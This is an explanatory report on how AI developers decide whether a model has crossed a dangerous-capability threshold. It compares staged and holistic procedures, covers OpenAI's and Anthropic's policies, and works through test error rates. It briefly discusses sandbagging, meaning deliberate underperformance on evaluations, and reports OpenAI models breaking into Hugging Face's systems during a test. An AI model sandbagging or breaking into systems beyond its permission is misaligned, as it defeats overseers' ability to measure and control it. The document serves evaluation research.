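# Holistic and staged decision procedures in dangerous-capability evaluation

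## What is decided when a model is tested for a dangerous capability, and by which procedures?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model and often during its training, sometimes with outside evaluators. They mostly test whether a model can help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out major cyberattacks, or automate AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on such risks, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

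Each evaluation ends with a decision about whether the model has the dangerous capability. If it does, the developer must add stronger safeguards, usually before release and in the most serious cases before any further training. Otherwise, the existing safeguards are enough. Evaluators usually have more than one kind of evidence, including automated test scores, specialist reports and occasionally trials with human participants, and these may disagree. They can weigh all the evidence together or go through the tests in sequence, each with its own cut-off. The two procedures can lead to different verdicts from the same results.

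### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, places it where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm beyond what existing tools allow. Most developers' policies compare evaluation results with such thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

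Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) concerns the CBRN-3 threshold (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), which a model reaches when it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy such weapons.

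Both wordings name a kind of person and a task, and both concern the difference the model makes. A threshold therefore describes a model as used by a particular kind of person. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of uranium enrichment. A model may explain the process, but it does not supply centrifuges or fissile material. The explanation barely helps an ordinary person, while a state with scientists and a civilian nuclear industry may gain from it.

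No test measures such a quantity directly, and Shah and colleagues give several reasons. The threshold's wording is abstract, so someone has to decide how much help is "meaningful" and which weapons count before anyone can write a test. Ethics or cost usually rules out testing the full task, since no evaluator can let amateurs build a bioweapon to find out whether they succeed. Evaluators also cannot test continuously, so a model might cross the threshold between two rounds of tests. To allow for this, developers set the pass mark short of the threshold, with a safety buffer measured in computing power or months. A model that reaches the mark has, by design, probably not yet reached the threshold.

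### What stands in for the threshold

Evaluators use proxy tasks, which are safe to set and on which performance should rise and fall with the dangerous capability. Multiple-choice questions cost the least. Open questions with human graders cost more, and so do agent tasks, in which the model works through a practical problem with software tools. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model at length and judge how useful it would be to an attacker. In a human uplift trial, participants attempt a difficult but harmless task, some with the model's help and some without, and the evaluators compare the two groups.

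Automated tests are the easiest source of scores, but a verdict may depend mainly on other evidence. In a September 2026 review of Anthropic's finding on novel chemical and biological weapons for Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR concluded that most of the finding depended on the model's failures in expert and non-expert red-teaming.

The proxies can also support different conclusions. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a 153-participant laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, which found no significant effect on the completion of multi-stage work. The results are compatible, because someone who can write a sound protocol may still be unable to complete the laboratory work. The null result is also weak evidence about later models. But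 an evaluator who had only the protocol study would lean towards judging a model dangerous, while one who had only the laboratory trial would lean against it.

A score also depends on how much effort evaluators put into elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and training to bring out the most a model can do. Shah and colleagues mention a case in which researchers raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times after letting the model use tools and reason step by step. Because a result can always be improved further, OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in actual use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls thresholds meaningful only where the evaluation behind them is rigorous. Its good practices include large enough samples of participants, access to versions of the model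 that do not refuse dangerous requests, and checks for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. Small samples can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is, while refusals and sandbagging only make it look weaker.

Evaluators choose in advance a test score that will count as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. OpenAI calls this score an indicative threshold, and Google DeepMind has used the term "alert threshold" for it in what it calls early warning evaluations. A flag is a result that suggests the model has the capability. Most flags are scores above an indicative threshold, but an alarming report from a red-teamer can also be a flag.

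A rule-out test is one that any model with the capability should pass, so failing it is evidence that a model lacks the capability, but passing it proves little. For example, a model that cannot answer questions about routine laboratory work can hardly guide a novice through it, but a model that answers them all may still be a poor guide. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers to adapt, sets two conditions for using a task as a rule-out test. The task must look like a prerequisite of the capability, and the model must be robustly unable to do it, even after the kind of effort that a malicious actor with full access to the model might make. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same logic to cyberattacks. It asks evaluators to defend both the choice of tasks and the cut-off, because if either is wrong, failure does not show that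 the model lacks the capability.

Under METR's draft, the developer publishes two scores for each capability. The first is the score below which the developer is confident that a model has not reached the threshold. The second is the developer's best estimate of what a model that has reached the threshold would score. Many tests leave a gap between the two, and a score in that gap does not establish whether the model has reached the threshold.

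### The two errors and what they cost

A false negative, or miss, occurs when evaluators judge that a model lacks a capability it has. A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when they judge that a model has a capability it lacks. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless models it doesn't flag. Both terms also apply to a procedure made up of several tests.

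A set of tests may be good at detecting moderate dangers but poor at detecting extreme ones. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats sensitivity as a function, r(y), which is the rate at which a set of tests detects that a system can reach danger level y, leaving aside any tests for dangers worse than y. A sensitivity figure is therefore meaningful only if the threshold is stated. The paper places all dangers on a single scale from mild to severe, which is a simplification because the danger from one AI system varies greatly with who uses it.

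The consequences of each error depend on which safeguards the developer ties to the verdict. If the test misses a dangerous capability, the developer releases the model with ordinary protections, and anyone who can get past them can use the capability. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can withdraw them.

After a false alarm, the developer adds protections that the model did not need. The package that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 shows how extensive these can be. By Anthropic's count it has more than 100 security controls, including limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold the model's weights. It also uses additional AI models to screen requests and answers in real time, which takes computing power and, Anthropic acknowledged, would occasionally affect legitimate queries. Anthropic calls a wrongly blocked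 query a "false positive" too, but that error concerns a single query, whereas a false alarm about the model exposes all its users to such errors with no gain in safety. A false alarm at OpenAI's "Critical" thresholds would have much larger consequences, because OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A developer can correct a false alarm. Anthropic, for example, reserved the right to remove its new protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them. This is a reason to tolerate more false alarms than misses, but not an unlimited number. Shah and colleagues point out that safeguards can restrict beneficial uses and slow development, and want them to begin where the risk justifies these drawbacks.

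### Four procedures under two names

The word "holistic" covers two different procedures. In a holistic judgement, reviewers look at all the evidence and reach one verdict without a fixed formula. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" in this sense and counts the soundness of the test methods as part of the evidence. With a composite score, evaluators combine several test results into one number by a fixed formula, such as a weighted average, and compare that number with a single threshold.

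With both a composite score and reviewers' judgement, a strong result on one test can make up for a weak result on another. In a composite score, the weights are set before the results are in, so any two people who apply the formula to the same results get the same verdict. Reviewers who exercise judgement decide how much each test counts as they go. They can discount a test that turns out to be faulty, which a formula cannot do, but two panels may reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

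The term "staged" covers both the order of the tests and the rule for combining their results, which are distinct. In a staged procedure, evaluators run tests in order, each with its own threshold, and use each result to decide whether to run the next test. They order the tests mostly to save resources. METR's draft, for instance, begins with inexpensive benchmarks and reserves intensive evaluations for models that do too well on them.

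Evaluators can combine test results under an all-flags rule or an any-flag rule, whether or not they run the tests in sequence. Under the all-flags rule, a model counts as dangerous only if every test flags it. Under the any-flag rule, one flag is enough. When evaluators stop a sequence early, the rule depends on what they conclude from stopping. If they clear the model at the first test that does not flag it, they are applying the all-flags rule. If they declare the model dangerous at the first flag, they are applying the any-flag rule.

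### Two opposite meanings of "gate"

People often describe staged procedures as a series of gates, but "gate" can refer to two different rules. Suppose evaluators have two tests for one biological capability, a cheap automated quiz and an expensive trial with novices. "The quiz is a gate" may mean that the quiz must flag the model before evaluators run the trial, which is the all-flags rule. "Each test is a gate" may mean that the model must get through both tests without a flag before release, which is the any-flag rule.

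| Quiz | Trial | All-flags rule | Any-flag rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Flag | No flag | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
| No flag | Flag, if anyone ran it | Not dangerous; the trial never takes place | Dangerous |
| No flag | No flag | Not dangerous | Not dangerous |

The two rules give different results in the two middle rows. If a model does badly on the quiz but would have greatly helped the novices, the all-flags rule clears it without running the trial that would have exposed the mistake, so no record of the mistake exists. If a harmless model happens to do well on the quiz, only the all-flags rule lets the trial correct the error.

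Adding a test to the sequence under the all-flags rule can only shrink the set of models that count as dangerous, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. Under the any-flag rule, another test can only enlarge that set, with the opposite effect on errors. The size of these effects depends on the tests' error rates and on how much their mistakes overlap.

One document can contain both rules. In METR's draft, a model stays under the light regime only if it scores below the cut-off on every benchmark, so one score at or above a cut-off is enough to move it out. Between stages, a clean result is decisive instead, because a model that scores below every cut-off never faces the intensive evaluations. To compensate, the draft sets the early cut-offs well below the performance of human experts, so that few dangerous models should score under them. CSIS also uses "gate" to mean the point where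 a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a given actor, which is close to a capability threshold and unrelated to the sequence of tests.

### The verdict when the evidence is inconclusive

Besides an order and a combining rule, every procedure has a default, written down or not, which is the verdict that stands when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence is often inconclusive because a score falls between "clearly absent" and "probably present", a trial has too few participants, or the experts disagree. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) calls for experts to reach a consensus on whether the measured capability exceeds the threshold, which is a reasonable aim but gives no verdict if they haven't agreed by the release date. Anthropic found that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold, so the difficulty also grows where the verdict matters most.

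Evaluators can treat a model as dangerous by default until someone shows otherwise. They do this in a precautionary designation, where they treat a model as having crossed a threshold because they cannot rule out that it has. Anthropic made such a designation for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under a policy that required the higher safeguards for any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold. The opposite default is to treat a model as below the threshold until the evidence shows that it has crossed it.

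A developer can also conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold while remaining uncertain. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, and it released the related Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. Whether a model has crossed a threshold and which safeguards it needs are thus separate decisions, even where a policy links them.

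The default for inconclusive results can affect the verdict more than the combining rule does. Suppose the quiz and the trial in the example above are both inconclusive. Evaluators who follow the all-flags rule but count every doubtful result as a flag will call the model dangerous. It will be cleared under the any-flag rule, which is otherwise stricter, if evaluators count doubtful results as no flag. In a staged procedure, a cautious default has to apply at every stage. If a doubtful quiz result is enough to clear the model, the model never reaches the trial, and a cautious default there has no effect.

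## How do AI developers decide that a model has crossed a threshold?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published step-by-step procedures for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The 2025 versions both start with inexpensive measurements that help decide whether a model needs closer study, and end with a holistic judgement by a few senior people. Neither company uses a composite score to reach its verdict, although Anthropic's 2025 policy uses something close to one to decide when full tests are due. The procedures differ mainly in which models get the full tests and what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Both companies revised their approach in 2026, Anthropic more thoroughly.

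### The sequence in outline

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the forum's members, a group of large AI developers, test their models. It distinguishes three kinds of assessment, which differ in cost and in how closely they resemble a real attack.

A relative capability assessment takes the least work. It compares a new model with earlier ones, mostly on benchmarks. The developer can clear the new model if it is less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards. The developer can also clear a model that is about as capable as an earlier one if safeguards made the earlier model safe and the new one will have the same safeguards.

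A bottleneck assessment tests a model for abilities that would overcome what specialists regard as the main obstacles to causing severe harm. For example, if novices mostly fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skill, evaluators test whether the model can help a novice carry out laboratory protocols. A threat simulation imitates a large part of an attack, for example as the task in a human uplift trial.

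The forum presents these methods as a sequence. If comparison with earlier models cannot show that the new model is below the threshold, evaluators look for a bottleneck that the model does not remove. If they find none, they can run a threat simulation, which also helps them judge whether planned safeguards are adequate.

This sequence follows the all-flags rule, because it ends as soon as one assessment clears the model. The same rule applies inside the bottleneck assessment, where a developer can clear a model that lacks just one of the several abilities an attack requires. The forum acknowledges that this reasoning fails if specialists pick the wrong bottleneck, or if an attacker can get the missing ability from another model.

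To reduce the chance of missing a harmful capability, developers may send more models to the next stage than the scores strictly require. The Frontier Model Forum justifies this on the grounds that a miss is worse than a false alarm. A modest rise in benchmark scores may not matter if a model is far below a threshold, since even a large measurement error would not put it near, but a small rise close to the threshold may reflect real progress towards it. Benchmarks can also fail to measure a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, so specialists may need to examine a model that has gained one even if its general scores are low.

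In practice, developers don't always follow this order. The forum describes developers running different assessments in parallel, or running a human uplift trial early to check whether a supposed bottleneck is real. It says capability assessments inform decisions about safeguards in several developers' policies, including Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

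### OpenAI's automated tests and its Safety Advisory Group

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets thresholds before any testing begins, and only for capabilities whose risks meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe, new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A capability that fails one criterion may still be a subject of research, but it has no "High" or "Critical" threshold. Nuclear and radiological capabilities have none, partly because OpenAI considers it impossible to study nuclear weapons development fully outside a classified setting.

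The framework also requires testing for every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and for any AI agent that substantially advances what such systems can do, even if only employees will use it. A major change to an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, also requires testing. Minor updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) need testing only if their capabilities have risen unexpectedly. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the decision falls to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

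OpenAI runs every covered model through automated tests with indicative thresholds, which it calls scalable evaluations. These should measure what a determined attacker could get from the model, so OpenAI uses the model's most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI intends to publish the weights, the tests should also account for fine-tuning by outsiders. If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes this or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true score.

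Staff then compile the results, with any observations that affect their interpretation, in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. If the automated test results were below their indicative thresholds, it may conclude that the model has not crossed the capability threshold and recommend no further action. Or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming, consultations with specialists or laboratory studies by outside evaluators.

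OpenAI's procedure therefore runs in stages but ends in a holistic judgement. Even the move to the next stage depends on the group's judgement, since it can order a deep dive on a model with low scores or find that a model has crossed a threshold without a deep dive. The OpenAI framework also does not specify how to combine scores, including whether one high score among many low ones is enough to prevent the group from clearing a model at this stage.

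OpenAI says it starts with automated tests because it needed testing to keep up with more frequent releases, which became possible when advances in reasoning let it improve models with less additional training. It planned periodic deep dives to check the automated tests' accuracy, though the framework sets no schedule for them. Some deep dives have to cover models with low scores, because checking only the models that the tests flag can reveal false alarms but not dangerous capabilities that the tests missed.

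The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group may also ask independent experts for their opinions, which it weighs with the other evidence. OpenAI has committed to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a final decision.

### When Anthropic's policy required full tests

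OpenAI runs its automated tests on every covered model. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if a preliminary one found it "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment.

A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it showed a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order an assessment at any time. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing.

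Effective compute expresses an improvement in test performance as an equivalent increase in the computing power used for training. If a new model performs as well as the baseline model would have with four times the training compute, its effective compute is four times as high. The measure captures better algorithms as well as larger training runs. Anthropic planned to track it using a composite score, weighted across datasets in fields such as coding and science, and described the method as an open research question. It measured the other improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for them.

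The choice of baseline matters because developers often improve models in small steps. Suppose a company fully assesses model A and then builds three more, each with 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before.

| Model | Compared with its predecessor | Compared with model A |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| C | 1.6 times | 2.56 times |
| D | 1.6 times | 4.1 times |

The company measures each model against model A, so the increases multiply and model D needs a full assessment. Model D then becomes the new baseline. If the company compared each model with its predecessor instead, none would ever reach the factor of four. Smaller increases only delay the full assessment. With increases of 10 per cent, the fifteenth model after A would be the first to exceed the limit. The six-month condition works in the same way for gains from better prompting, tools or fine-tuning.

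A model can still have almost four times the effective compute of the last one Anthropic fully assessed without getting a full assessment itself. This is a minor risk if the earlier model was far below the threshold, but a serious one if it was just below. In that case, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual factor of four until the stronger safeguards were ready. A dangerous capability could also cross its threshold before a full assessment was due if it grew faster than the combined score.

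In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It did so because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Version 2.2 also used a rule-out test for the automation of AI research. Anthropic accepted that a model was below both thresholds in this area if the model could not independently do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. The company would begin testing for the thresholds themselves only once a model could do these tasks.

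### A failure to show safety

In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available ways of improving it after training. This took four kinds of evidence:

- an account of the most likely and most consequential threats, with a convincing case that it omitted no substantial one;
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, with an explanation of the results and a check that they did not come from faults in the tests;
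- a demonstration that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, even without its safety training;
- an informal forecast of how far further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next round.

The company compiled this evidence in a Capability Report to argue that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the argument succeeded. Before releasing the model, they had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

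If Anthropic could not make this showing, it had to treat the model as it would one that had crossed the threshold. While upgrading to its AI Safety Level 3 protections, it would assess the model again to confirm that it was sufficiently far below the next threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated that there might be a substantial period in which it could not rule out the risk, even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. The designation of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 followed from this rule.

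The final step was a holistic judgement, but with a fixed verdict for doubtful cases. A serious gap in any of the four kinds of evidence could keep a model from being cleared, much as a single flag does under the any-flag rule. Anthropic's rule also affected the developer's incentives, because weak tests made it harder to avoid extra safeguards, whereas they make it easier when evaluators must prove danger.

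The rule applied only to doubts that arose in the comprehensive assessment. A model below the "notably more capable" standard never reached that assessment, so uncertainty about its capabilities had no effect unless the Responsible Scaling Officer intervened.

Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. According to the policy's changelog, predefined tests could miss emerging risks or be more cautious than the threshold warranted. The most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

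### Doubtful cases at OpenAI

The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has no equivalent rule. The Safety Advisory Group can request a deep dive when it is in doubt, but the framework does not specify what to decide if the evidence is still inconclusive afterwards.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal obligations, goes somewhat further. It serves as OpenAI's public framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the EU code, it is the public summary of how OpenAI assesses and mitigates "systemic risks". OpenAI (2026) announced that the *Preparedness Framework* would remain the foundation of its approach.

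The steps are largely the same. Automated tests come first, other evidence such as red-teaming helps check them, and the verdict is a holistic judgement. The newer document also provides for rule-out tests and safety margins. As an example of such margins, it cites OpenAI's precautionary designations, made without direct evidence that the models had crossed a threshold.

Such a designation has the same effect as one under Anthropic's 2025 rule, but Anthropic had committed to making it in every case, while OpenAI says it has done so in certain cases. OpenAI did so again in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced, based on internal tests and expert assessments, that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its Astra model. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* replaced this with a positive finding on 1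 September.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses three risk tiers instead of the "High" and "Critical" levels in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. For biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, the upper two tiers are worded almost the same as those levels, but the severe harm they are meant to prevent is defined much more broadly. It includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, compared with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, in the *Preparedness Framework*.

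OpenAI considers both a model's tier and the risk that remains after safeguards when deciding whether it may release the model. It records why it considers that risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that conclusion. For harmful manipulation, such as using a model to influence elections, OpenAI expects monitoring after release to be more useful than evaluations beforehand, so its procedure may not produce a verdict on this capability before release.

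### Anthropic's change from fixed thresholds to risk arguments

Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company was unsure whether they had passed it, and the science of evaluation could not settle the question.

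The company gave biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick, easy tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

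Anthropic could still reach a decision in these cases by following the precautionary rule, and it applied the stronger safeguards. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other developers to act. A finding that Anthropic could not rule out a danger was weak evidence for that purpose.

Anthropic had other reasons. It considered the political climate hostile to regulation and thought that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements planned for more capable models. It also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. These are reasons for changing what Anthropic promises to do about a dangerous model. The ambiguity of the tests would not alone justify weaker promises, because it is a reason for changing how Anthropic identifies such a model.

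The main document is now a Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's released models, along with certain models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each threat, it presents the evidence on the models' capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the remaining risk. It must also discuss whether Anthropic believes a model has crossed a threshold and, if the company thinks the benefits justify the risks, explain why.

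The policy still contains capability thresholds, but the company says it cannot specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed them. It has also stopped listing the exact controls that future models will need, because it found these lists too rigid. For each threshold, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about the risk, for example that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Capabilities and safeguards are therefore assessed together, whereas version 2.2 covered them in separate reports.

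The threshold for automated research shows how much judgement this decision can involve. Under version 3.4 of the policy, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the increase. The policy defines a doubling as two years of progress in one. For instance, if AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve about 81-fold in a year.

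No test of a single model can establish whether this threshold has been met. Reviewers have to estimate how fast AI would have advanced otherwise and how much of the difference is due to automation. The July revision added that the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define in measurable terms.

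Anthropic does not have to time its Risk Reports to model releases, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. As in version 2.2, a new model is compared with models that have already been assessed, so a series of small improvements should eventually require a new assessment. The policy no longer gives a figure, such as the factor of four, for when this happens.

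Specialists at the company draft each report, and other employees comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both must approve if the case depends heavily on the argument that the model adds relatively little to the danger from other developers' models (the "marginal risk" argument).

Anthropic requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. The trust can request a review in other cases. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks independent bodies would ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

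Version 3.4 does not repeat the rule that a model counts as having crossed a threshold if Anthropic fails to show that it is safe. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against the production of known chemical and biological weapons, so the safeguards it introduced as a precaution remain. For other thresholds, the policy sets no default verdict for inconclusive evidence, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to decide, as they did for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

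### Reviews before each stage of use

In August 2026, OpenAI was also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A month earlier, during a test, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

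OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from isolated research to use by employees, and again before release to customers. Each review checks whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and for the access it will have. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model. Later it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

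These reviews are also gates, but they control where OpenAI may use a model, not whether it is judged to have a dangerous capability. A model above a "Critical" threshold could pass if its protections were strong enough, while a less capable one could fail because its protections were poor. The reviews also begin before the decision about release, which matters for a capability such as hacking because a model may cause harm during testing.

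The table compares how the main written procedures reach a verdict.

| Procedure | First step | What leads to the next step | Who decides | Verdict under doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, typical sequence | Comparison with earlier models | The comparison cannot clear the model | The developer | None fixed; developers may lean towards more testing |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | Automated tests of every covered model | The Safety Advisory Group requests a deep dive | The Safety Advisory Group; OpenAI's leadership rules on its recommendations | None fixed; in some cases OpenAI has treated the threshold as crossed |
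| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Comparison with the last fully assessed model | Fourfold effective compute, six months of other improvements, or the Responsible Scaling Officer's decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Treated as crossed, once a comprehensive assessment has begun |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk assessment for a report every three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model requires a separate analysis | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases also the board and the trust | None fixed |

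## Do sequential tests miss more dangerous models than a joint assessment?

In the Frontier Model Forum's typical sequence, evaluators clear a model at the first test that does not flag it. They miss at least as many dangerous models as they would with any one of those tests alone, and usually more. Evaluators who declare a model dangerous at the first flag miss fewer, but raise more false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, neither sequence can catch more dangerous models than an ideally weighted composite score. The gap is smaller when the tests tend to make the same mistakes.

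### Two tests under each rule

Suppose evaluators have two tests for one capability. Each flags 90 per cent of dangerous models (a sensitivity of 0.90) and wrongly flags 20 per cent of harmless ones (a specificity of 0.80). Suppose also that the tests err independently, so if one test misses a dangerous model, the other is no more likely to miss it than any other dangerous model.

Under the all-flags rule, evaluators catch a dangerous model only if both tests flag it. The chance of this is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so they miss 19 per cent of dangerous models, compared with 10 per cent for a single test. The chance that both tests wrongly flag a harmless model is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, so specificity rises from 0.80 to 0.96.

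Under the any-flag rule, a dangerous model goes undetected only if both tests miss it, which happens 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent of the time, so sensitivity is 0.99. Only 0.80 × 0.80 = 64 per cent of harmless models pass both tests, so the other 36 per cent cause false alarms.

If s₁ and s₂ are the sensitivities of the two tests and p₁ and p₂ their specificities, the general formulas are:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
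|---|---|---|
| All-flags | s₁ × s₂ | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) |
| Any-flag | 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) | p₁ × p₂ |

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) extends these formulas to any number of independent tests. It also shows that the error rates are the same whether doctors run the tests at the same time or one after another. Stopping a sequence early therefore saves tests without changing any verdict.

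With three tests of the same quality, the all-flags rule has a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.99. The any-flag rule has a sensitivity of 0.999 but clears only about half of the harmless models. A majority rule, which flags a model when at least two of the three tests do, does better than a single test on both measures, with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.90. This rule is a simple composite score because it counts the flags and compares the total with one threshold.

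The any-flag rule raises far fewer false alarms if each individual test rarely raises one. Böttcher and colleagues consider three rapid COVID-19 tests. Each detects only 68 to 75 per cent of infected patients but is almost never positive in anyone else. If the tests erred independently, counting a patient as infected after any positive result would detect 97.5 per cent of infections, with a false-alarm rate of 1.3 per cent.

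### Why the first threshold should be lenient

A sequence that flags a model only when every test flags it can't be more sensitive than its least sensitive test, because a dangerous model missed by any one test goes unflagged. *Assessing the diagnostic accuracy of a sequence of tests* (Thompson, 2003) shows that this holds whether or not the tests err independently.

The limit matters because evaluators usually put the cheapest test first, and it may also be the least sensitive. If a quiz flags 60 per cent of dangerous models and the trial after it would flag 99 per cent, the sequence catches at most 60 per cent. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in medicine, where an insensitive first test keeps patients who have the disease from getting a better second one.

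Evaluators can avoid most of this loss by lowering the first threshold. Suppose this raises the first test's sensitivity to 0.99 and reduces its specificity to 0.50, while the second test's sensitivity stays at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.80. The sequence then has a sensitivity of 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, less than one percentage point below the second test alone. Half the harmless models still skip the costly second test. METR's draft policy follows this approach with its low early cut-offs.

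The table shows the results of applying these procedures to 1,000 models, 100 of which are dangerous, assuming that evaluators stop testing a model as soon as its verdict is certain.

| Procedure | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Second tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 10 | 180 | 0 |
| All-flags | 19 | 36 | 270 |
| All-flags, lenient first threshold | 11 | 90 | 549 |
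| Any-flag | 1 | 324 | 730 |

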